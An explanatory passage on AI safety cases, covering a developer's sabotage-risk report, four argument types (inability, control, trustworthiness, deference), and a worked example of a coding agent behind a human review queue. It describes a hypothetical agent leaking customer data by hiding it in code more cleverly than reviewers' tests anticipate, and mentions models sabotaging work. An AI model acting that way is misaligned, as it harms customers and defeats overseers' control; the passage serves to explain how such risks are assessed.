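No developer offers a certificate that a general-purpose model is safe. Developers publish test results, descriptions of their safeguards and, increasingly, arguments that the remaining risk is acceptable. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, based on evidence about the models' behaviour, abilities and monitoring. This kind of report is close to the safety cases that nuclear operators and car manufacturers prepare.

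In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguish four arguments that a developer of advanced AI could use:

- **Inability:** the system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, even if it tries.
- **Control:** outside measures would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause a catastrophe but will reliably choose not to.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

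Certificates fit the second argument best, because control measures are often ordinary software with a clear specification. The first argument depends on tests that may fail to reveal what a model can do. The third would need a formal definition of trustworthiness that a verifier could apply to a large neural network, and nobody has one. The fourth relies on advisers, so someone would still have to show that the advisers can be trusted.

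Suppose a company wants to argue that a coding agent can't leak customer data. It proves that the agent's partition connects only to a review queue, where people examine all code before it leaves. To test the reviewers, the company plants 100 pieces of code containing hidden customer data, and the reviewers catch every one. The company can then be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 3% of such attempts. Even a flawless proof of the partition doesn't lower this bound for an agent that tries to leak data through its code. The agent may also hide data more cleverly than the test's designers did, in which case the bound doesn't apply.

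A safety case also needs updates, because users keep finding new ways to make models misbehave. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, presents a Gödel-style proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. If the company replaces the agent with a more capable one, the partition's proof still holds because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the agent, but the company has to test the reviewers again with harder examples.
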